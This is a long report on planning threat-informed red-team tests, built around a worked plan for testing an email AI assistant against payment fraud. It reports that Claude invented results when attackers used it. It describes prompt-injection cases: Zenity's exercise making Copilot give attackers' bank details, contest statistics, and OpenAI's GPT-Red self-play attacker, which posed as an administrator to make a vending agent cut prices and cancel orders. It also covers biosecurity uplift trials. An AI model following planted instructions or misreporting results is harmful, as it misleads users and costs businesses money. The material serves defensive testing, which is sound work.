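| Attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations | B2 | Anthropic could see the requests, but its report includes no outside confirmation |
| Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work | B3 | Anthropic estimated this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and gives no detailed method |
| The Chinese state sponsored the group | B3 | The report states this without setting out the evidence |
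| Less experienced groups could now run large attacks of this kind | B3 in 2025, B2 now | This was a prediction, and the NCSC and CrowdStrike have since described cheap attacks that need little instruction |

A tester who wants to reproduce the group's methods can rely mainly on the first claim. The third claim matters less because the red team doesn't need to know which government paid the group.

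Only independent sources can improve a claim's number. The many news outlets that covered the campaign repeated Anthropic's account, and Guru and colleagues used Anthropic's data when they analysed it again in 2026, so neither counts as independent. But Microsoft published its own report on one of the Russian group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, two months before Anthropic's September report. An analyst could reasonably give the claim about that method a 1.

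### Correcting for what the record leaves out

Threat reports describe only attackers who were caught. Anthropic noticed the espionage group because its activity went on for so long, and a smaller, slower operation might have escaped notice. The NCSC warns that attack frameworks may become harder to detect if their developers start to care about stealth.

Comparing two independent lists of attackers gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose the email assistant's vendor has identified 40 criminal groups from its accounts, investigators know of 30 from victims, and 12 groups are on both lists. The vendor has then found 40% of the investigators' groups. If it has also found 40% of all groups, there are about 100 in total, and 42 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because groups careful enough to evade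 the vendor are also more likely to evade the investigators.

Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it found rather than typical misuse. A company that based its profile on them would probably overestimate an ordinary fraudster. Datasets that include routine cases, such as the 832 accounts, are a better guide to the average attacker. A vendor could go further by examining a random sample of its banned accounts.

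A developer also sees only the activity on its own products. OpenAI notes that attackers seldom stay on one platform and may use several models in one operation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that the 832 accounts probably underrepresent the most capable attackers, who can use other models. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer. Investigators' reports and decoys can fill some of this gap, because they record attacks regardless of which model the attacker used.

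Companies that publish threat reports often sell protection as well. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) introduces a report on autonomous attacks and promotes Google's AI defence product in the same sentence. The report may still be accurate, but a company using it as evidence should separate what Google observed from its conclusions about what customers need. The company can also give extra weight to statements that run against a seller's interest, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results. Even these can be ambiguous, since describing a model as dangerous also presents it as capable.

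Identifying attackers is becoming harder. Investigators used to take sophisticated methods as a sign of a state, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable clue because AI gives lone criminals similar abilities. Analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly write new software for each victim, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. Red teams can best deal with this by describing how attackers behave instead of naming them. If a company knows that somebody sends three careful emails a week and asks for a change of bank details, it can reproduce that behaviour without knowing who the attacker was. It still needs some idea of the attacker's motives to predict when he will give up.

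The record also goes out of date quickly. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen to match that year's record number of software fixes. Two months later, the NCSC reported that attacks had risen markedly since September. A profile the company wrote that summer from the best available evidence would have needed changes by the end of November.

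Some parts of a profile should last longer than others. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. The company could therefore review the criminal group's goal once a year, and its tools, costs and number of queries every two or three months. It should date and grade each entry so that the testers can see which numbers are old or weakly supported and also test higher values for those.

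## Turning intelligence into an emulation plan

The company now has a dated and graded profile of the criminal group. To know what to do on the first day of the test, the red team also needs an emulation plan, which sets out one attacker's methods in the order the attacker would use them, the limits of the test, and a definition of success. Planners usually start from a shared catalogue of attackers' methods, so that analysts, testers and defenders all use the same name for the same action.

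### ATT&CK and ATLAS

The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a network. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as phishing, and may have narrower sub-techniques, such as phishing with an attachment. A procedure is how a particular group used the technique, such as sending accounts clerks a fake invoice just before the end of the month. ATT&CK also has a page for each known group, listing the techniques that published reports attribute to it.

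The October 2026 version covers 182 groups and 61 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Its largest part, on company networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The new campaigns include attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. A plan should name the version it uses, because the categories also change. In April, MITRE split one tactic for avoiding defences into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to that month's *Updates* (2026).

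ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Fourteen of its 16 tactics also appear in ATT&CK, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes the other two. AI Model Access covers how much of a model the attacker can reach, from sending it questions to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on. The criminal group's trial accounts with the assistant's vendor would come under AI Model Access.

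ATLAS is much smaller than ATT&CK but is growing fast. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By May 2026 it had about 101 techniques, and by July 68 case studies. Many of the additions concern AI agents. The September release added techniques for planting false material in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and using its tools to send data out. An attacker who made the email assistant forward confidential messages would be using the last technique.

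Some of this growth came from a project with banks and security companies. The project contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. ATLAS now has a new release every month.

### Which entries rest on real attacks

ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the 68 in the July release (MITRE, 2026), 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises, mostly demonstrations by researchers and security companies. At most 17 of the incidents involve a real attacker, because in one, a researcher found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had left its private code open to anyone who registered.

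Several of the real attackers made a lot of money by simple means. Two people in China got past a tax office's facial recognition system and collected $77 million with fake invoices. A man claimed unemployment benefits in California under stolen identities and received at least $3.4 million. He got past an automated identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photograph on his forged licence.

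All five case studies in which somebody hijacked an AI assistant through its user's email are exercises. In the one closest to the company's problem, the security firm Zenity tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024. Copilot added incoming email to the material it searched when answering questions. Zenity's researchers sent an email containing their own bank details and hidden instructions. When a user asked for the details needed to pay a supplier, Copilot gave the researchers' account and made the answer look as though it came from a trusted document. The test proved that this step could work, but it isn't evidence that criminals have tried it. In another of the five, researchers made Copilot leak company data without the user opening the email. Microsoft has since fixed that flaw, and MITRE reports no evidence that anyone exploited it.

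Real attackers planted instructions for an AI system in two of the incidents, and neither attempt worked. In one, malware contained a message meant to make AI scanners declare it harmless, but the message had no effect on the models that researchers tried. In the other, someone inserted instructions for deleting users' files into an Amazon coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped the code from running.

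Another real attacker did steal email from people who happened to be using AI agents, but through an ordinary software trick that didn't involve deceiving a model. The attacker published a connector for sending mail through the email service Postmark, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then changed it so that they received a copy of every message.

Techniques in ATLAS also have a maturity rating. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The rating applies to the technique in general, and a narrower version of the technique can have a lower one. For example, acquiring public AI material is rated Realized, but acquiring public datasets is only Demonstrated. Before the company assumes its criminals would use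 a Realized technique, it should check what the attackers in the case study wanted and what kind of system they attacked.

### From a group's record to a plan

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes a free library of emulation plans for conventional cyberattacks. Its plan for FIN6, a criminal group known for stealing payment card data, is a useful model because the group wants money, as the email assistant's attackers do.

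Planners first choose a group whose goals and usual victims match the organisation they are testing. FIN6 would suit a retail chain better than a defence ministry. They then collect published reports on the group and record each of its methods as an ATT&CK technique, along with the procedure the group used. The procedure is important because "phishing" alone could mean a thousand identical messages or a single carefully researched one.

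Next, the planners put the adversary's methods in order. The FIN6 plan has two phases. In the first, the attackers get in, explore the network, gain more privileges and collect data. The second contains the group's possible objectives, such as stealing card data from tills or installing ransomware. A red team with little time can assume that the first phase has succeeded and start with the second, provided it reports that it did so.

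The order also shows which steps depend on others. ATLAS records each case study as a linked sequence, and one from Microsoft's AI red team has eight steps. The testers researched the target model, entered the network with a valid account, found the model and its training data, and copied them out by conventional means. They then used the stolen model to prepare deceptive inputs, checked them, and submitted them through an exposed interface on the live service. If the company had protected its accounts better, the testers might never have reached the part that involved AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a tool called Attack Flow that turns evidence from an incident into a diagram of connected steps.

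Published reports nearly always leave gaps. An investigator may know that a group had a stolen password but not how the group got it. The planner has to choose a plausible method and mark it as an assumption, so that nobody later mistakes it for intelligence. If the whole attack depends on one such assumption, it is worth preparing a second version of the plan without it.

The plan also needs rules of engagement, which state what the team may do. An entry on AI red teams that MITRE added to ATLAS in July 2026 lists what these rules should cover, including the systems, accounts and techniques the team may use, the dates and resource limits, how to handle evidence, and when to stop. According to the entry, planners should also define success in advance, with one set of measures for the effect on the AI and another for the effect on the whole operation.

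This kind of preparation is routine in cybersecurity but rare in published work on AI. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams, none of which reported a planning stage before the attack. The review also covered 69 papers on cyber red teams, but none of those teams exploited an AI component, so neither set contains a complete example of a planned attack on AI.

### What Caldera automates

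Caldera is free software from MITRE that carries out the technical steps of a plan on a test network. The tester installs a small program on each computer that the attack is supposed to have reached, and a central server sends it commands. Each command performs one technique, such as listing the user accounts on the machine. Caldera can choose the next command based on what earlier ones found, and can reuse a discovered username in a later step. Automating the steps makes it easy to repeat the same attack after the defenders change something.

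People still have to select the group, grade the evidence and decide what to assume. Caldera also usually starts with an attacker who can already run commands on a machine. This is a problem for the company because the criminals who attack the email assistant don't need that access and only have to send an email and wait.

Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's first emulation scenarios for AI cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and include scripts that let the tester swap one model for another. In May 2026 the code was still awaiting public release, and the Caldera plugins for it were still being planned.

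### How banks separate intelligence from attack

Financial regulators have gone further than most in requiring tests based on intelligence. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for national authorities. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial institutions selected by regulators to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years.

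The three schemes work in much the same way. A small control group inside the bank arranges the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the network. A specialist intelligence company studies who might attack the bank, what they would want and what they could learn about the bank from outside. It then writes a report with several attack scenarios. A red team turns the scenarios into a plan and carries it out on the bank's live systems. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review the attack together.

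The intelligence provider must come from outside the bank. DORA lets some institutions use their own staff as testers, but they must bring in external testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use external ones. A red team that wrote its own intelligence report would be tempted to conclude that the bank's most likely adversaries use the methods the team is best at. Separating the two jobs makes this less likely. The testers and the intelligence provider still have to talk, because the testers may find errors in the report.

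DORA's detailed rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack, not counting preparation and intelligence work. DOT&E found that most American military cyber exercises last only a week or two. The longer period lets the red team work slowly enough to stay hidden, and the staff on watch need practice against attackers who do this.

The Bank of England's anonymous summaries of CBEST test findings show the same basic weaknesses recurring: poor passwords, excessive access rights, badly configured or unpatched systems, staff who fall for deception, and monitoring that misses intruders. The Defense Science Board similarly reported that the Pentagon's red teams never needed advanced methods. An ordinary penetration test might have found many of these faults, so the summaries are weak evidence for the value of the intelligence report. The report may help mainly by directing the attackers to the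 systems a real enemy would want and by persuading the tested bank's directors that the attack was fair.

A full test of this kind would cost the email assistant's owner more than it stands to lose. The owner could still keep the roles separate cheaply by having one person write the criminal group's profile and another lead the attack. The vendor could also commission one intelligence report for all its customers.

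### A plan for the email assistant

The plan stays within the limits in the criminal group's profile. It combines ordinary payment fraud with Zenity's exercise and labels each part with its source.

| Step | What happens in the test | AI weakness? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research | The team uses public sources to find a supplier and the clerk who pays it | No | Ordinary payment fraud |
| 2. Preparation | The team sets up a sender address that resembles the supplier's and opens trial accounts with the vendor | No | Ordinary fraud; the number of accounts is an assumption |
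| 3. Practice | The team spends up to 2,000 trial queries developing an email that misleads the assistant | Yes | Exercises and the *LLMail-Inject* contest |
| 4. Delivery | The email passes the company's spam filter and reaches the clerk's mailbox | No | Ordinary phishing |
| 5. Hijack | The clerk asks the assistant for the supplier's bank details, and it gives the team's account | Yes | Zenity's exercise |
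| 6. Changed detail | The clerk enters the new account in the payment system | No | Ordinary payment fraud |
| 7. Payment | An umpire decides whether the money would have left and whether the bank would have recovered it | No | Assumption, based on the bank's experience |

Five of the seven steps involve no AI weakness. The company could stop the attack at step 6 by calling the supplier on a known number, even if the assistant failed every time.

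In step 5, the team has to wait for the clerk to ask. If the company pays this supplier once a month, a week-long test would probably miss the only time the planted email matters. The group's eight weeks would cover about two payment dates. The testers could have a cooperative employee ask the question on the first day, but the plan should then record that they skipped the wait. A second version of step 5 could have the assistant email a colleague from the clerk's own mailbox to request the change, which is closer to what the *LLMail-Inject* contestants had to achieve.

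The rules of engagement need to protect people outside the company. The team should invent the supplier or use one that has agreed to take part. The account must belong to the company, and someone in the finance department who knows about the test must be able to stop a real payment. The team may not contact the bank or threaten the clerk. Afterwards it has to delete every planted email, because the assistant might otherwise find one months later and give a clerk the wrong account.

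The company's claim is about profit, so the test succeeds for the attackers only if step 7 does. The team should still record each step separately. Suppose that 80% of the emails reach the mailbox, the assistant finds the email in half of those cases when the clerk asks about the supplier, and it gives the false account in half of the cases where it finds it. The clerk then enters the account 40% of the time, and half of the resulting payments are lost for good. These figures are invented, and each one counts only the attempts that got through the step before. The chance that one attempt ends in a lost payment is

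*0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04*

or 4%. A test of the model alone would report an attack success rate of 50%, which says little about whether the criminals would bother. At 4%, as calculated earlier, the group recovers its cash costs by attacking ten companies. If a rule about telephoning suppliers cut the clerk's figure from 40% to 10%, the group would need forty.

The records should also show why the clerk changed the account. If the clerk read the planted email, believed it and never consulted the assistant, the criminals would still be paid. The company would learn something valuable about its invoice checks, but the result wouldn't count against the claim that nobody can profitably hijack the assistant.

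### Objections to planning from records

Catalogues of techniques are easy to treat as checklists. A red team can try one version each of 90% of the techniques and report 90% coverage, even though an attacker could use other versions. In *Windows Security Case Study Part 2*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense uses Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to China, to show how high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in coverage of the ways to carry them out. For the email assistant, "prompt injection tested" could mean that the red team tried a single one-sentence prompt that no criminal would send.

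A good plan avoids some of this because it starts from a goal and includes only the techniques that lead there. But a list of techniques still doesn't fully describe an adversary. Two groups could use all seven steps above and differ greatly in how long they wait, how many clerks they approach and what they do after a failure. The plan therefore has to include the profile's limits on time, money and risk, and it should leave the team some freedom to change its methods during the test.

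A harder problem is that records describe the past. *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead* calls ATT&CK a "curated historical knowledge base" built from published reports, and says it can't show how many campaigns are under way. Somebody has to notice an attack, investigate it and publish an account before it can appear in ATT&CK, and the criminals may have changed their methods by then. Monthly releases shorten the last part of this delay but can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

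The usual reply is that attackers' aims and general approach change more slowly than their tools. That seems right for payment fraud, where someone always has to persuade a company to pay the wrong account. It is less reassuring for steps 3 and 5, where both the assistant and the attacks on it could change within months. ATLAS partly makes up for this by including researchers' demonstrations, which can precede criminal use. But a planner who relies on these demonstrations is forecasting, and criminals may never want to use some of the techniques.

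The records of attacks on AI are also thin. Eighteen incidents, some of them frauds against face recognition, are too few to show how often criminals use each technique or which they prefer. Sinha and colleagues disagree with people who conclude that AI systems differ so much from other software that borrowing cybersecurity's methods will hold testers back. They argue that attackers take the easiest route through either kind of system. The email plan partly supports them, since the thin records affect only two of its seven steps and there is plenty of evidence about the rest. But those two steps are the reason for testing the assistant. The company should mark them as the weakest part of the plan, try several versions of each, and replace them as soon as somebody documents a real case.

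The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also published F3, a catalogue of the methods fraudsters use. It may be a better source for this plan than ATLAS, because most of what the criminal group has to do is fraud.

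## Choosing who or what plays the attacker

The company can't hire the criminals to carry out the seven steps in the plan for testing the email assistant, so another person or a program has to take their place. The company can still use the criminals' actual tools, as the Pentagon would prefer.

### Six candidates

The table compares the usual candidates. The entries are typical, and individual people and programs vary a lot.

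| Candidate | Skill | Motive | Time | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Similar to an ordinary user's | Pay by the task or hour | Minutes to hours | Usually a chat window | Low |
| Security professionals | Strong on networks, variable on AI | Fee and reputation | Days to weeks | Whatever the contract allows | High |
| Subject experts | Deep in one field, such as fraud or biology | Fee or curiosity | Hours to days | Often the model alone | High |
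| Prize competitors | Anything from beginner to world-class | Prizes and rank | Weeks, part-time | An artificial scenario with quick feedback | Low per attempt |
| Automated attackers | Depends on the model and its training | Only the goal that testers set | Hours, without rest | Often more than an outsider has | High to build, low to repeat |
| Recorded real attacks | That of whoever wrote them | Genuine | None, since they can't react | Fixed when somebody recorded them | Very low |

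None of these matches the criminal group in every column. A former fraud investigator knows what makes an accounts clerk trust a supplier's email but may never have attacked a language model. A security professional can set up the lookalike sender address but may write a clumsy invoice. Crowdworkers would be too weak for this test, though they might be better than experts at representing a bored customer who tries to embarrass a chatbot.

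How testers pay people affects the attacks those people write. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest that offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and $8,000 to the overall winner. Someone chasing the $200 would cut the small talk that makes a fraudulent email convincing, which a criminal has no reason to do. The scoring was also stricter for people, whose attacks counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. An automated attack counted as long as the agent completed the attacker's task. Comparing the two success rates directly would therefore understate what the people could do.

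Cost rules out some good matches. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the expense and slowness of manual testing as the main reasons for automating it. If a professional costs $1,000 a day, three of them working for the criminal group's full eight weeks would cost $120,000. That is more than twice the $50,000 the group hopes to gain from one payment, so few companies would buy the test.

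### People competing for prizes

The best recent evidence on human attackers comes from the contest that CAISI used to show that every leading model it covered could be broken. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest over three weeks in 2025, with a prize pool of $40,000. Each contestant saw a conversation in which an AI agent was about to read outside content, such as an email, a web page or a file. The contestant then wrote text to plant in that content. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

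The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, or less than $5 per success.

These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could experiment freely and submit an attack for judging only when it looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 12.8% succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early contest with an even wider gap, in which 7.7% of practice prompts worked but 83.2% of submitted ones did. Anyone comparing a contest with a criminal campaign has to decide which of the criminals' emails count as practice.

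The contestants had more information than a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked model providers to switch off their extra filters. But contestants could send only one message, so they couldn't follow up on the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message.

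That seems right about information but not about skill. The 3.2% is an average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A criminal group that recruited this person, or copied the template, could do much better than the average contestant.

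The setting also mattered. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against coding agents and 4.8% against agents that used other software tools. The organisers had based the coding scenarios on transcripts of real work, and they suspect that the models resisted better because the material resembled their safety training. If so, an artificial scenario can make a system look weaker than it is, even when the attacker closely matches a real adversary.

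The contest also helps to show how well recorded attacks work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of those recorded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. If the email assistant runs on a strong model, replaying attacks that beat a weak one will produce a low success rate however capable the criminals are.

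Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also added a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the software that companies deploy, which should make the setting more realistic.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI described an automated attacker that had beaten human contestants in scenarios from this contest. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that OpenAI began with its GPT-5.5 model and trained it further by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders improve by competing with one another. A typical round of training on prompt injection works like this:

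1. The training program picks a task for a defender, such as making slides from downloaded reports, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as sending private data to an outsider.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email or a single search result.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies what happened and revises it.
4. Software and other language models check the final attack. If it breaks the rules, GPT-Red earns nothing.
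5. The program plants the attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harmful action happens, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
6. The program adjusts both models so that whatever earned a reward becomes more likely.

As the defenders learn to resist an attack, it stops earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

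Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by taking scenarios from the 2025 contest and replacing the human-written attacks with ones written by models. The target was GPT-5.1, as in part of the original contest. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without practising, and considerably better when it could practise on the target. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, substantially above that of the human contestants.

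So some of the advantage came from practice and some from training. The human contestants had also practised on live models, but they saw only the responses, while GPT-Red's tool for querying a target can return much more. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. The contest scenarios fixed the place to attack and the goal in advance, which left people little chance to use this ability.

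GPT-Red also worked against a real business, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that chats with customers, orders stock and sets prices. GPT-Red was given a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It posed as a trusted administrator, which a human fraudster might also have tried.

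OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time in the contest scenarios. GPT-5.6 also resisted every recorded human attack from the 2025 contest, though one was first misgraded as a success. But Wallace and colleagues had kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some whole types of task, out of the training. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Replaying only the human attacks would not have revealed these weaknesses.

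The result below 4% also may not hold for other attackers. GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, so a person with different habits might do better against it than GPT-Red does.

### How realistic the "realistic attacker" is

Wallace and colleagues say they designed GPT-Red's limits to represent a "realistic attacker". GPT-Red can alter only one tool response (a piece of information the agent gets from outside) or a few files that carry no special authority. It can't change the files that tell an agent how to behave. OpenAI enforces these limits because an attacker in training can otherwise earn rewards by changing things that no outsider could reach.

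Other parts of the arrangement are generous, as a comparison with the criminal group shows.

| | GPT-Red in training | The criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| What it can alter | One tool response or a few unprivileged files | The emails it sends |
| What it knows beforehand | Usually the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack | Whatever it can find out from public sources |
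| What it learns from a failed attempt | Sometimes everything the defender did, often with token probabilities | The assistant's ordinary replies on trial accounts, and usually nothing from the company |
| Number of practice queries | Limited | 2,000 |
| Delivery | Testers put the attack where the defender will read it | The email has to pass a spam filter, and the assistant has to find it |
| Price of getting caught | None | Lost accounts and possibly arrest |

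The token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word or word fragment, may be the biggest advantage. Suppose a change to an email raises the chance that the assistant gives the false bank account from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A criminal who tries each version once will probably see two failures, but an attacker with the probabilities will see that the second version is a hundred times more likely to work and keep improving it. GPT-Red may therefore need far fewer queries than the group to find the same attack.

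Guaranteed delivery also raises the measured success rate. In the email plan's invented figures, the assistant reads only 40% of the emails that the criminals send. An attack that works on half of the emails read would therefore have a success rate of 20% at that stage, compared with 50% if every email were read.

The company could correct for most of this by withholding the probabilities, hiding the clerk's messages, stopping the attacker after 2,000 queries and multiplying the result by the chance of delivery. The corrected test would still be realistic only if the criminals were as skilled as GPT-Red. They may not be today, but their tools are improving. If the company has no access to GPT-Red, it could let an ordinary model practise on the assistant, since practice also helped GPT-5.5.

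### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Human testers may fall behind, partly because the models they attack keep getting more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) by having language models attack one another with four jailbreak methods that imitate human testers. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

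The researchers turned this into a formula:

*logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79*

The logit of a proportion *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. To forecast human attackers' success, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human would score 89.8% on the exam. For that attacker, the formula gives a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80%, 31% against an equally capable model, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

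These figures are better as a guide to the trend than as predictions. An exam score doesn't measure a developer's work on safety, and four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores implied. In the 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance, which could easily have been due to chance. Human testers also apply what they learn from one target to another, which a fixed exam score doesn't reflect.

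Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that special training might make a model a much better attacker than its score suggests. GPT-Red is now good evidence of this, because it began as GPT-5.5 and became much better at attacking.

The criminals can use AI too, so the testers should have the same models, including the best one the criminals can get. If the company hired three people and banned them from using AI, it would be testing against a weaker group than the real one, and the difference would grow with each new free model.

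Panfilov and colleagues also found that attacker models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than in science and engineering. They suspect that persuasion is an important part of the skill. A correlation among models is only weak evidence about people, but it gives the company some reason to prefer a tester who understands fraud to one who understands neural networks.

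### Who stands in for a malicious novice

A chatbot developer worried about a novice who wants help with a biological weapon needs to know how much the model would help that person, and skill at breaking into systems is irrelevant to that question. An uplift trial estimates this help by giving some people access to AI and comparing their performance with that of people who have only the internet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers and governments increasingly cite these trials in important decisions, so the choice of participants matters.

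Early trials found little effect from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that a 100-person OpenAI study of GPT-4 found at most a mild benefit, which may have been due to chance, and that a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists some laboratory trials with only eight or ten participants.

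Two larger trials, both published in February 2026, had different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices work in a laboratory on tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices questions and programming tasks on a computer.

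| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates | 57 people, of whom 47 had a science or engineering background and could program |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Pay | Hourly, plus a bonus for completing the protocol | Hourly with no performance bonus for most people who did the written tasks |
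| Result with the internet only | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with AI as well | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Just over 17% accuracy |

The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect, so its result doesn't prove that AI doesn't help. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did get further through most of the procedures, and the researchers later estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

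Still, the AI models did much better on written tests than at helping people in the laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, notes that one of the models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a model's mistakes. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

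In the computer-based trial, AI made novices about three and a half times as accurate. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so a person who copied the model's answers might have done better. A trial with novices can therefore underestimate what a model makes possible.

"Novice" also covered quite different people. Half of those in the laboratory trial were studying or had studied a biological science or related field, although none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Some of the biology novices in the computer-based trial had experience of testing language models or writing prompts for them, which may be one reason the models' safeguards gave them so little trouble. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards,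 though this doesn't quite show that they overcame them easily.

### Pay, supervision and the lack of malice

Several features of the laboratory trial probably made the participants more successful than a real attacker would be. They had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret. They received hourly pay and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, while someone working alone might give up after a few failures. The developers had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

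Other features of the exercise probably made the participants less successful. The rules banned studying at home and getting help from other people, both of which a committed attacker would want. Participants could also stop for the day after four hours, and they lost only a bonus if they failed. Someone with more at stake might have practised all night.

Some of these conditions affected both groups equally, so they could change everyone's success rate without changing the benefit of AI. Others could change the benefit itself. If a determined person would learn to use AI better than a paid student does, the trial underestimates the benefit. If he would find an expert to help him anyway, AI may help him less than it helped people who had to work alone.

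GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial, says researchers can't yet tell whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. It also urges researchers to start piloting trials with experts, although these are harder to design. Trained biologists may be more dangerous than novices using the same model, because they can recognise its mistakes.

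Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Both trials also used models from around mid-2025, which are now well behind the best available.

Recruiting people who want to cause harm would be unethical, so testers have to approximate malice. They can pay a large bonus for success, allow study outside the laboratory, and let participants ask other people for help on harmless versions of the tasks. If the benefit of AI changes little when the bonus rises from $100 to $5,000, motivation is less likely to explain the result.

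### Why automated attackers need limits

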